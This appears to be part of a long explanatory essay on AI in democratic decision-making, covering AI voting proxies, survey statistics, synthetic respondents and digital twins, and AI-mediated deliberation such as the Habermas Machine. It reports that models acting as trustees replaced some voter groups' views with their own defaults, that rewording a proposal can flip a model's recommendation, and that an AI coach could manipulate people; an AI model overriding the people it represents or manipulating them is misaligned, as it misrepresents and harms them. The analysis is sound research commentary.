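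*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in both roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied incomes and politics. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on each person's behalf on two sets of policies. The first set covered carbon emissions, genetically modified food, tariffs, fluoride in water and school vaccination, on which experts largely agree. The second covered contested issues, including abortion, immigration, the minimum wage and prison terms. The researchers also recorded each model's default answer, which it gave when it had no voter to represent.

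As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes and a no would serve her in each of the next six five-year periods, from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the scores for each option with this formula:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. In a simpler version, the model gave each option one short-term and one long-term score.

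Suppose a limit on carbon emissions scores 40 for a coal miner in the first period and 60 in every later one, while no limit scores 55 throughout. The limit wins by 340 to 330 when α is 1, but loses by about 98 to 108 when α is 0.5. The model's estimates are the same in both cases, so whoever sets α decides how the miner's proxy votes.

On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the models' own defaults. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The change was very uneven across groups of voters:

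| Imaginary voters | Votes matching the model's default, as delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trustees also moved towards expert opinion on issues where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and Republican profiles' agreement with expert opinion rose from 68 to 87 per cent. GPT-4o mini was an exception, mainly because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

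The models' defaults matched expert opinion on all five policies that had a well-supported answer, so a trustee that drifted towards its default would have produced the same improvement as one with better judgement. The study also could not measure how accurately either role represented people, because the voters were imaginary. Its clearest finding is that these now-old models, when told to look after voters' interests, replaced the supposed views of some groups far more than those of others.

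A delegate is easier to check, because Ana can say whether it voted as she would have. If a trustee votes against her wishes, its supplier can always answer that she would agree if she took a longer view. But a delegate needs a view to copy, and Ana may not have one on most of the ninety questions. Hall's students were often unsure what they thought, and it sometimes felt as though Claude was doing the thinking for them. On obscure bills, a proxy designed as a delegate may therefore have to act as a trustee.

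### What citizens might gain

If a parliament votes on 500 bills a year and each takes an hour to study, a citizen who wanted to vote on them all would need almost ten hours a week. The AI Frontiers excerpt adds that poorer people tend to vote less, so equal access to AI proxies could give them a more equal say. Without a proxy, citizens may often not vote. When the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part.

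Some evidence suggests that people would accept being represented this way. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans help divide a budget among AI safety priorities by three methods. They rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. They rated the agents' discussion about as fair as their own. However, the others in the discussion were all AI agents, and the budget had no real consequences. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans.

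### Shared errors and the power of suppliers

Millions of proxies built on one model could all make the same mistake, and like any correlated error, this would make the majority less reliable. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote unsupervised were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649, where identical texts score 1). In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same phrase. Hall's group found that AI models in Japan steered left-wing voters to the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties.

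Campaigners could also exploit such errors. Hall found that small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal could easily reverse an AI system's recommendation. A lobbyist could privately test drafts on the most popular model until it recommended one, then file that version.

One remedy is to use several models, preferably open ones that anyone can download and inspect, but variety alone may not be enough. Opinions from agents that Habermolt's users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747, though that figure is based on only 107 opinions.

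Open models are a better answer to suppliers' power. Hall asks whether an agent would faithfully file a complaint against the company that built its model, when that company can alter the agent at any time. He wants suppliers to owe owners something like a trustee's legal duty of loyalty, backed by technology that can detect violations. One reader of Free Systems went further and called for agents that citizens own, that anyone can audit and that run on several free models.

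Owning their proxies doesn't give citizens equal influence if the proxies negotiate. In simulated discussions by Anthis and colleagues, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if her agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less. A citizen with a better model or more cunning instructions could therefore get more of what she wants while her neighbours get less. Proxies that only cast votes avoid this problem because each proxy's vote counts once.

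### Consent and the habit of judging

A vote normally shows that a citizen took part in a decision. If Ana's proxy votes on a bill she has never heard of, the vote shows only what a model predicted from her file, which is uncomfortably close to Multivac's method in "Franchise". Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves and not just for their results, so language models should be kept out of formal decisions and used instead to strengthen public debate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, likewise favour AI that supports discussion without replacing human choice.

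A defender of proxies could reply that Ana chose hers and can dismiss it, and that elected representatives already vote for her on bills she has never read. This reply is stronger if she reviews her proxy's votes than if she switched it on six years ago and forgot about it. If the proxy's authority lapsed every year unless she renewed it, each renewal would show that she still wanted a proxy, though not that she agreed with its votes.

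She might also lose practice in making up her mind. In 2023, Schneier on Security's *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* predicted that proxies would greatly increase participation while distancing people from the work of understanding politics. The AI Frontiers excerpt argues that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and that a proxy therefore can't simply discover them. Fulay, Demir and colleagues hope for the opposite effect among investors who now ignore company votes, because a proxy that explains a surprising vote might get its owner interested. Nobody has yet followed owners long enough to find out whether proxies make them more or less engaged.

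Audits would help owners notice when a proxy no longer represents them, but experience with Habermolt suggests that few would audit theirs unprompted. An electoral office could adapt the test from Hall's class by asking a random sample of owners to vote on a few proposals before seeing how their proxies had voted. The results would show how often proxies erred, and for which groups, without relying on volunteers.

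People could also keep the most important votes for themselves. Lavi proposes separate procedures for legislative decisions of different orders, much as constitutions make some rules harder to change than others. But somebody has to decide which questions are major, and a series of minor decisions can add up to a major one. The town's proxies might approve removing one parking space a week until none were left. If 2 per cent of residents could demand a human vote on any question, the town wouldn't have to rely on its AI administration to recognise the important ones.

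## Estimating what the public thinks

A town that can't hold a vote on every parking space can survey a sample of residents to estimate what they all think. Such an estimate is cheap enough to repeat every month, so it could guide many small decisions that would never reach a ballot. Whether it could also authorise them is a question of legitimacy, separate from its accuracy. Researchers tested the accuracy of such estimates heavily in 2025 and 2026.

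### What the margin of error leaves out

Suppose the town picks adults at random and asks whether they favour the bus lane. If n people answer and a share p of them say yes, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a sample and the share in the whole town. In about 95 per cent of random samples, the share is within 1.96 standard errors of the town's true share. For 1,000 people and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 0.0158, and the margin is 3.1 percentage points. If 52 per cent of the sample favour the lane, a majority of the town may still oppose it. Halving the margin requires a sample four times as large. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 gives much the same margin in a city of 100,000 as in a country of 100 million.

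The formula accounts only for chance in who gets picked. It assumes that everyone the town picks will answer, but few people do. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes one of the better American samples, a standing panel of randomly selected adults. In August 2026, 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members whom Pew approached completed a survey, which gave a margin of error of 1.6 points. But once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, the response rate is 3 per cent.

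A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who answer think like those who don't. But suppose the town is evenly split, and 4 per cent of the lane's supporters answer but only 3 per cent of its opponents do. Four in every seven answers then come from supporters, so measured support is 57 per cent instead of 50. That error is more than twice the margin of error for a sample of 1,000, and it would be just as large with a sample of a million.

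The wording of a question also affects the answers. "Should buses run faster on your street?" and "Should your street lose its parking?" could both be asked about the same bus lane, but they would probably get different majorities. Pollsters look for such problems by asking people how they understand a question and by giving different versions to different respondents. Pew did both before asking people to name the world's superpowers, as Silver (2026) describes in *What We Learned From a Survey Experiment About Global ‘Superpowers’*.

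Many cheap online polls also attract bogus respondents because they are "opt-in", which means that people sign themselves up, usually for a reward. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) defines bogus respondents as survey-takers who make no effort to answer truthfully and just want to finish quickly and get paid. Some of them now use chatbots. When Pew sorted written answers by quality, some of the answers it classed as probably AI-generated contained phrases such as "As an AI".

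A few bogus respondents can greatly inflate a poll's estimate of how many people hold a rare opinion. If 2 per cent of genuine respondents hold a view, and a tenth of the sample ticks "yes" to everything, the poll will show about 12 per cent holding it. Keeter (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, warned that an opt-in poll may have misled the public in this way about Holocaust denial among young Americans. Removing bogus respondents generally helps, but Pew found no single method that does so reliably. Checking names against the official list of voters increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

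It is hard to know how large these errors are in a policy poll, because there is no count of everyone's opinion to check it against. Election polls can be checked against results, but this is a harder test because pollsters must also predict who will vote. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, argues that surveys are well suited to measuring attitudes to issues, but that people are bad at predicting whether they will vote. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that polls before the American midterm elections of November 2026 got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

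### Multilevel regression with poststratification

A pollster can use the census to correct for some kinds of nonresponse. Suppose 40 per cent of the town's adults have no car, but only 20 per cent of the 1,000 people who answer the survey have none.

| Group | Share of the town's adults | People in the sample | In favour of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No car | 40% | 200 | 70% |
| Car | 60% | 800 | 40% |

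In the raw sample, 140 of the 200 people without cars and 320 of the 800 car owners favour the lane, which is 46 per cent overall. Poststratification corrects this figure by weighting each group by its share of the town's population. People without cars make up 40 per cent of the town and car owners 60 per cent, so estimated support is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 per cent, a majority in favour.

Relying only on a group's own answers works poorly when the group is small. A national survey might include only five people without cars from this town, and all five might favour the lane, but that is weak evidence that every such person in town does. Multilevel regression combines the five answers with what the rest of the survey suggests about similar people. In a simple version, the local figure gets a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of local answers and k is the variance among people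 within a town divided by the variance between towns. If 70 per cent of people without cars favour such lanes nationally, and towns typically differ by about 10 points, k is roughly 20. Five answers then get a weight of one fifth, and the estimate is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70, or 76 per cent. Two hundred local answers would get a weight of 0.91.

The full method, known as MRP, has four steps:

1. Survey people across the country and record characteristics such as age, education, car ownership and home town.
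2. Fit a regression that predicts each person's answer from those characteristics, with the compromise described above for small groups.
3. Take from the census the number of people in each "cell", meaning each combination of characteristics, in each town.
4. Multiply the predicted support in each cell by the number of people in it, add up the results for a town, and divide by the town's population.

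MRP can thus produce an estimate for a town where the pollster has spoken to hardly anyone. It assumes that the town resembles others with similar residents, which would be wrong if the town's bus company had just collapsed. MRP also cannot correct bias within a cell. If the people without cars who answer surveys are keener on buses than those who don't answer, giving the respondents more weight will not remove the error.

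### Simulated respondents and digital twins

Researchers can also simulate respondents with a language model instead of using the regression. The researcher writes a short description of a person, for example a 52-year-old woman in Ohio with a degree and a mortgage who leans Republican, and asks the model to answer a survey question as that person would. The model either picks an option or gives a probability for each. Repeating this for a thousand descriptions that match the census proportions produces a synthetic poll.

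A digital twin starts from much more data about one real individual. For the public dataset Twin-2K-500, 2,058 Americans spent almost two and a half hours on average answering more than 500 questions on their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The simplest twin is a model given one person's answers and then a new question. Other researchers have used transcripts of long interviews, trained models further on records of human behaviour, or written software that finds the earlier answers most relevant to each new question.

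People don't always give the same answer twice, so developers often score a twin relative to its owner's consistency. If a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers when she retakes a survey, and her twin matches 69 per cent of her answers, the twin's relative score is 86 per cent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the best-known favourable results in this form. Twins that used interviews and surveys of 1,052 people scored 86 per cent, while simulated respondents that used only demographics scored 74 per cent. The first Twin-2K-500 twins scored 88 per cent.

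Such scores are less impressive when compared with random guessing. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its owner answers 5 is off by a sixth of the scale, so a common measure of accuracy gives it 0.83. Random guessing scores well over 0.5 on the same measure. A government also can't judge from a single score whether a method is good enough for its purpose. Verasight, an American company with a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of real people, usefully separates four tests: national percentages, subgroups, individuals, and questions that a model can't have seen in its training data.

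### National totals

Synthetic polls do best on national percentages for familiar questions. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated respondents in the company's first tests came within four points of a real survey on common political questions. A large study of a "synthetic audience" built by the company Electric Twin had even more favourable results. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology at New York University and the London School of Economics, said in comments published by CMOtech UK that simulated answers fell within the range of real people's on most of the questions. Another supporter, Electric Twin co-founder Ben Warner, stresses in Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* that the study had independent oversight. However, the study compared the simulated answers with online panels, and where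 those panels contain bogus respondents, matching them is weaker evidence of accuracy than matching a random sample.

Pew's researchers, who have a random sample, reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026. They built digital twins and compared the twins' answers with high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and tended to make some answers look nearly universal. Pew, too, depends on interviewing people for its income, though it is a nonprofit.

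Academics who don't sell polls have also found large errors. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation. The team, based mainly at Columbia University, invited the original Twin-2K-500 participants back and put the same questions to them and their digital twins, having announced in advance which outcomes they would measure. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations. The team calculated that asking ten people would have given about as good an estimate of the human average.

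Forecasting an election before it happens tests a language model on a result that can't be in its training data. Language models have matched the votes of about 90 per cent of respondents in past American election surveys, but the results of those elections were widely available online. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* therefore froze its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before election day. For each state, it drew 1,000 descriptions of people from a 21-million-cell table of the kind used in MRP and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate how each person would vote.

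| | Synthetic poll | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the gap between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. An error of 6.4 points in the gap between two candidates means about 3.2 points on each candidate's share, so the human polls did reasonably well for that distance from an election, and the synthetic polls were worse but not absurd. Verasight had adjusted its table of cells to fit the 2024 result, which may have made the synthetic polls understate a swing to the Democrats. Fourteen races in one year is a small test, especially if the errors share a cause, and one extra correct winner means little.

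### Subgroups

Errors in different groups can cancel out in a national total. Verasight's early simulations were within four points nationally on familiar questions, but were off by an average of 10 points for subgroups and by up to 30 for the smallest. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a later test of a twin system named THESEUS, in which the overall error was 6.6 points, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. A government that relied on such a system might badly misjudge opinion within each party even if its national estimate was roughly right.

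Studies differ on the direction of these errors. In the Senate test, simulated voters reproduced most of the divides between groups but understated their size, with the largest errors among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. THESEUS likewise pulled every party towards an even split. By contrast, Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

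*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) also found that models exaggerate, making gaps between groups two to four times too large. The study gave four models from Anthropic and Meta the demographics of real respondents to two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained as much as 67 per cent in one model's answers. Someone using the models' answers to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones.

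Some systems exaggerate the gaps between groups and others flatten them, so shrinking the gaps could correct one system but make another worse. Nobody can tell which correction a system needs without asking people in each group.

### Individual people

A synthetic poll can get totals right without any information about individuals, but an AI proxy needs information about the person it represents. The Columbia-led team compared its twins with three cheaper substitutes. In the table, accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to its owner's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict who will answer higher or lower, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

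| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guess, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Building the twins from five hundred answers produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy over using a few demographic facts, but it did raise the correlation between predicted and actual answers. For example, suppose two women with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics may answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins' answers rank the women correctly. Correlations were lower than average on political questions, and twins were more accurate for people with more education and income.

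Chen and colleagues compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics, and with slightly more elaborate statistical methods. No model beat the best of these methods. On the international survey, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best method.

Results from the Netherlands are more encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three models the earlier answers of Dutch panel members and tested how well they predicted the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. A model matched 48 per cent of answers exactly with no personal data, and 54 per cent with the best use of past answers. Past answers improved the estimates of overall percentages more. The distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers,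 where 0 means they are identical, fell from 0.53 to 0.30. The personas did best where most people agree and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, whose views a government would be least able to guess for itself.

They also failed almost completely to reproduce which people resemble one another across many questions. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with an American survey on a related question, how closely a person's views on different subjects are connected. This matters because a council may need to know whether the residents who want the bus lane also oppose paying for it.

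### Questions nobody has asked before

Simulated respondents have been least accurate on new questions, which public administration constantly raises. On two questions that pollsters ask all the time, THESEUS came close to a real poll: within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or more obscure questions it was off by as much as 12.8. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample can't remove a bias that all its members share. Simulated respondents can also miss some answers altogether. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that when questions let people choose several options, the model systematically left out some that real respondents had chosen.

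Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They asked a model to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, instead of having it play one person after another. Across 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups, the direct estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77 per cent of cases and needed far fewer queries. They could also predict the size of the error fairly well from the question and the group alone, which could help an administration decide when to send out human interviewers. But the study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and some of the survey results may have been in its training data.

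Many of the other tests also used models that their makers have since replaced. More capable models may do better, but greater capability has helped little so far. The Columbia-led team tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found nothing that beat GPT-4.1 overall. The larger models that Chen and colleagues tested stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one, and in Verasight's test of THESEUS, newer models and live news didn't help.

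### Combining people with predictions

A model can be useful without replacing anyone. Statisticians have a method, prediction-powered inference, that starts from the model's predictions for everybody and corrects them with a random sample of real answers. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the human sample

Suppose a model predicts the views of all the town's adults and puts average support for the lane at 58 per cent. The town then interviews 1,000 of them. The model had predicted 57 per cent support in this sample, but only 50 per cent say yes. The average gap is −7 points, so the combined estimate is 58 − 7, or 51 per cent. If the model overstates support throughout the town, it will overstate it by about the same amount in a random sample, so the correction removes the error. The correction can't remove errors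 in the human sample, such as those from nonresponse.

Weak predictions can make this simple version worse than ignoring the model. The remedy is to multiply every prediction, in both halves of the formula, by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the predictions drop out and only the human answers count. The best weight depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for those same people. With the best weight and a very large set of predictions, 1,000 human answers are worth about

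1,000 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.2, combining the predictions with the 1,000 interviews gives an estimate as precise as interviewing 1,000/0.96, or 1,042 people. At r = 0.7, the equivalent is 1,000/0.51, or 1,961 people, which would cut the margin of error from 3.1 points to 2.2. The choice of weight matters most when r is low. If r is 0.2 and the predictions vary as much as the answers do, the best weight is also 0.2, and giving the predictions full weight would make the estimate only as precise as one from 625 interviews alone.

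The twins' average correlation in the Columbia-led studies was just under 0.2, so they would add the equivalent of about forty people to a survey of 1,000. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.028 across 12 classic experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, which would add the equivalent of one person. They measured the correlation within each version of a task, so predicting the average effect could not raise it. In one experiment, on how the framing of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but gave almost no information about who would respond more strongly than others, with a correlation of 0.003.

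The researchers then tested the method on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help a great deal. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged a correlation of 0.222, equivalent to about fifty extra people per thousand. The researchers also tested whether twins could make up the shortfall if a study recruited only 90 per cent of its original number of participants. That would take a correlation of about 0.32, and it never worked in 500 simulated attempts at each of the 12 experiments.

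These results don't show that the formula is at fault, since a better predictor, perhaps a person's own recent answer to a similar question, might reach much higher correlations. But the correction always needs enough people in every group whose views matter. If the town surveys fifty residents without cars, the margin of error for that group is almost 14 points, however many twins the town runs.

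### What a government would have to publish

A ministry that acted on such estimates would have to publish its errors for each group, measured against real people, alongside the national figure, because a national estimate that is off by two points can hide an error of twelve points for Black adults or independents. The ministry should also publish the accuracy of a plain table of demographics, since a complicated model that can't beat the table adds cost and no information. Someone other than the supplier should measure the errors. Companies that sell human surveys have produced many of the unfavourable results so far, and the co-founder of a company that sells synthetic surveys has promoted one of the most favourable.

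Each estimate would also need to give the dates of the human answers, the census counts and the end of the model's training data. Verasight's 2026 forecasts started from the 2024 electorate, which may have changed since, and a correction for the model's errors can also become outdated. A model that overstated support for bus lanes by 7 points last spring may understate it after a winter of strikes. Wang and colleagues found that applying a correction from one sample of people to another often made the estimate less precise than using human answers alone. Once estimates bind the government, people will also have a reason to answer strategically, so old error rates may no longer hold.

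Finally, the ministry would have to show how its system performs on questions that nobody has polled before. Every three months, a statistics office could write twenty new questions, seal the system's predictions, put the questions to a random sample and publish every error. Even a perfect score would not show that the system can predict what people would say after studying an issue, because the test covers only what they say now. The office would also have to maintain a panel of people willing to answer, even as fewer and fewer people agree to take surveys.

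## Deliberation by citizens, with and without AI

Surveys mostly record opinions that people formed in passing. If the town wants to know what residents would think of the bus lane after studying it, the town can choose a few dozen residents by lot, pay them to study the bus lane, and then ask them. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. The two best-known kinds are the citizens' assembly, whose members write recommendations together, and the Deliberative Poll, whose members fill in a confidential questionnaire.

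### Assemblies and Deliberative Polls

The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households. They then randomly draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education. Over several weekends, the members read a briefing, hear from experts and people the decision would affect, and talk in small groups with a facilitator who tries to give everyone a turn. They put further questions to the experts, draft recommendations and vote on them. The government that asked for the recommendations is usually free to ignore them.

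Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021. Costs vary widely. Climate Assembly UK, which met over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or £4,800 per member. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a budget of more than €5 million for 150 members, or over €33,000 per member.

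The second draw can correct some of the bias that arises when most people decline the invitation. Climate Assembly UK even balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change. But no draw can include people who are unwilling to give up six weekends to discuss policy.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, then invite the same people to spend a weekend together. Participants receive a briefing document that sets out the competing arguments, discuss it in small groups with moderators, and question experts from opposing sides. At the end they answer the original questions again. They don't have to agree on anything, and nobody else in the room learns their answers.

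One of the best-documented cases is "America in One Room", which brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend in September 2019. Beforehand, 79 per cent of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live and work in the country legally. Afterwards, 40 per cent did. Democrats became less supportive of some of the more expensive social programmes. Views changed much less in a control group of people who stayed at home, so the event probably caused most of the change among participants. The comparison can't separate the effect of talking to opponents from that of the briefing or the experts.

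That matters because whoever writes the briefing may be able to steer the result. If 100 people vote independently, chance alone gives their result a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Members of an assembly aren't independent, because they have all heard the same experts and one another. If this gave each pair of votes a correlation of 0.05, the result would be only about as stable as a vote by 17 independent people. A vote of 60 to 40 in one assembly is therefore weak evidence of what a second one, with other experts, would decide. The town could test this by running two assemblies at once and having a different team prepare each briefing.

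In a post-AI state, the AI administration would be the obvious choice to write the briefing, and it may also have drafted the plan under discussion. Organisers of Deliberative Polls commonly ask an advisory group with opposing views to approve the briefing material, and the same rule could apply to AI-written briefings. This rule wouldn't stop the administration from choosing a narrow question. For example, a town could ask an assembly to set the hours of a bus lane without asking whether it wants the lane.

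### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation are all democratic goals, but that it is hard to achieve more than two of them at once. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote without requiring anyone to study the question. An open online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups and persistent individuals soon dominate. A mini-public gives its members an equal and careful hearing but excludes everyone else. In a well-known objection, the philosopher Cristina Lafont questions whether non-members have reason to accept its judgement.

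The cost alone makes it hard to escape the trilemma by inviting everyone. At Climate Assembly UK's cost per member, six weekends for 50 million adults would cost about £240 billion. It would also take several million facilitators. Much of the interest in AI comes from the hope that software could do the facilitators' work for almost nothing.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the most closely studied system of this kind and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a group of people with different views can all endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

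1. Each member of the group writes a short paragraph answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and gives reasons.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, called a personalised reward model, predicts from each member's paragraph how much she would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into one ranking of the drafts per member.
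4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The system shows the group the leading drafts, and the members rank these themselves.
5. The members criticise the winning statement in writing. The system uses their criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The exercise takes about 15 minutes per question. The system can combine the rankings by the Schulze method, which picks the draft that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, as Ana, Ben and Chloe's did, the method compares chains of majorities by the narrowest majority in each. An earlier version instead combined predictions of how strongly each member would agree. Its developers tried several formulas, from one that counted everyone equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied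 member. Rankings give people less scope to exaggerate, but somebody still has to choose the rule for combining them.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 is what distinguishes the machine from an ordinary chatbot that someone has asked for a summary. When the developers tested the system with parts removed, they found that this election contributed most to the members' approval of the statements. It can also go wrong without anybody noticing. Suppose the system has three drafts, X, Y and Z, and predicts these rankings:

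| Resident | Predicted ranking | True ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Ben | Y, X, Z | Y, X, Z |
| Chloe | Y, Z, X | X, Y, Z |

Under the predicted rankings, Y beats X by two votes to one and Z by three to none, but under the true rankings, X beats both. The model picked the wrong draft because it mispredicted one resident's ranking. The members' own rankings will correct the error if the group sees both X and Y. But if it sees only Y, Chloe can complain about Y's wording without knowing that there was a draft she preferred.

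### What the 2024 experiments found

The developers reported their experiments in *Science* in 2024. The experiments involved 5,734 people in groups of up to five. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. The machine produced its statements in seconds, compared with minutes for the human mediators.

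The 56 to 44 lead is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants picked at random, so the result is weak evidence about how the machine would compare with professional facilitators. The other findings may matter more. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort. Groups ended up less divided than they began. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight. A second experiment, with a demographically representative sample of people in the UK, produced similar results.

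The training data came from 2,110 people in the UK whom the team recruited through an online research platform, and over-65s were under-represented. No law or budget depended on the experiments, and people with nothing to lose can more easily agree to a paragraph on the voting age. If the paragraph decided who lost a parking space, they might write their opinions to sway the drafting model, or refuse to endorse any compromise. Experiments with hypothetical decisions can't show how often that would happen.

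### What the developers think is missing

The 2026 assessment by Tessler, Evans and colleagues lists many unsolved problems with the machine, even though it comes largely from the machine's own developers, who might be expected to favour it. The most basic problem is that the machine doesn't supply any evidence. Its developers deliberately concentrated on combining opinions fairly and left aside the quality of those opinions. If a group believes the misprinted leaflet about a twelve-minute delay, the machine will produce an eloquent statement of common ground based on the wrong figure. Its output is therefore closer to a well-edited expressed preference than to the considered preference that a Deliberative Poll tries to measure.

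Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI "expert on tap" could answer participants' questions, either from documents that people with different views have approved or by searching the web. It might also coach people who struggle to put their position into words. They warn that either kind of help could lead people to a predetermined conclusion, and that an AI coach that builds rapport with someone is well placed to manipulate them.

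Each participant also writes to the machine alone and never speaks to the others. This prevents confident speakers from dominating and lets people say what they might not say to a neighbour's face, but it may give fluent writers an advantage. Language models can be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, so a recent immigrant's ranking in the simulated election might contain more errors than a solicitor's. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. They also concede that members who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out what they have agreed.

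The experiments provide no direct evidence about large groups. A model can now read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody can easily check whether its summary is accurate or includes opinions that no one expressed. A statement that 1,000 people will endorse may also be too bland to guide anyone. Tessler and colleagues prefer to address these problems by working upwards in stages. They would divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and have the machine write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements into one. Any resident could compare her table's statement with the one above it.

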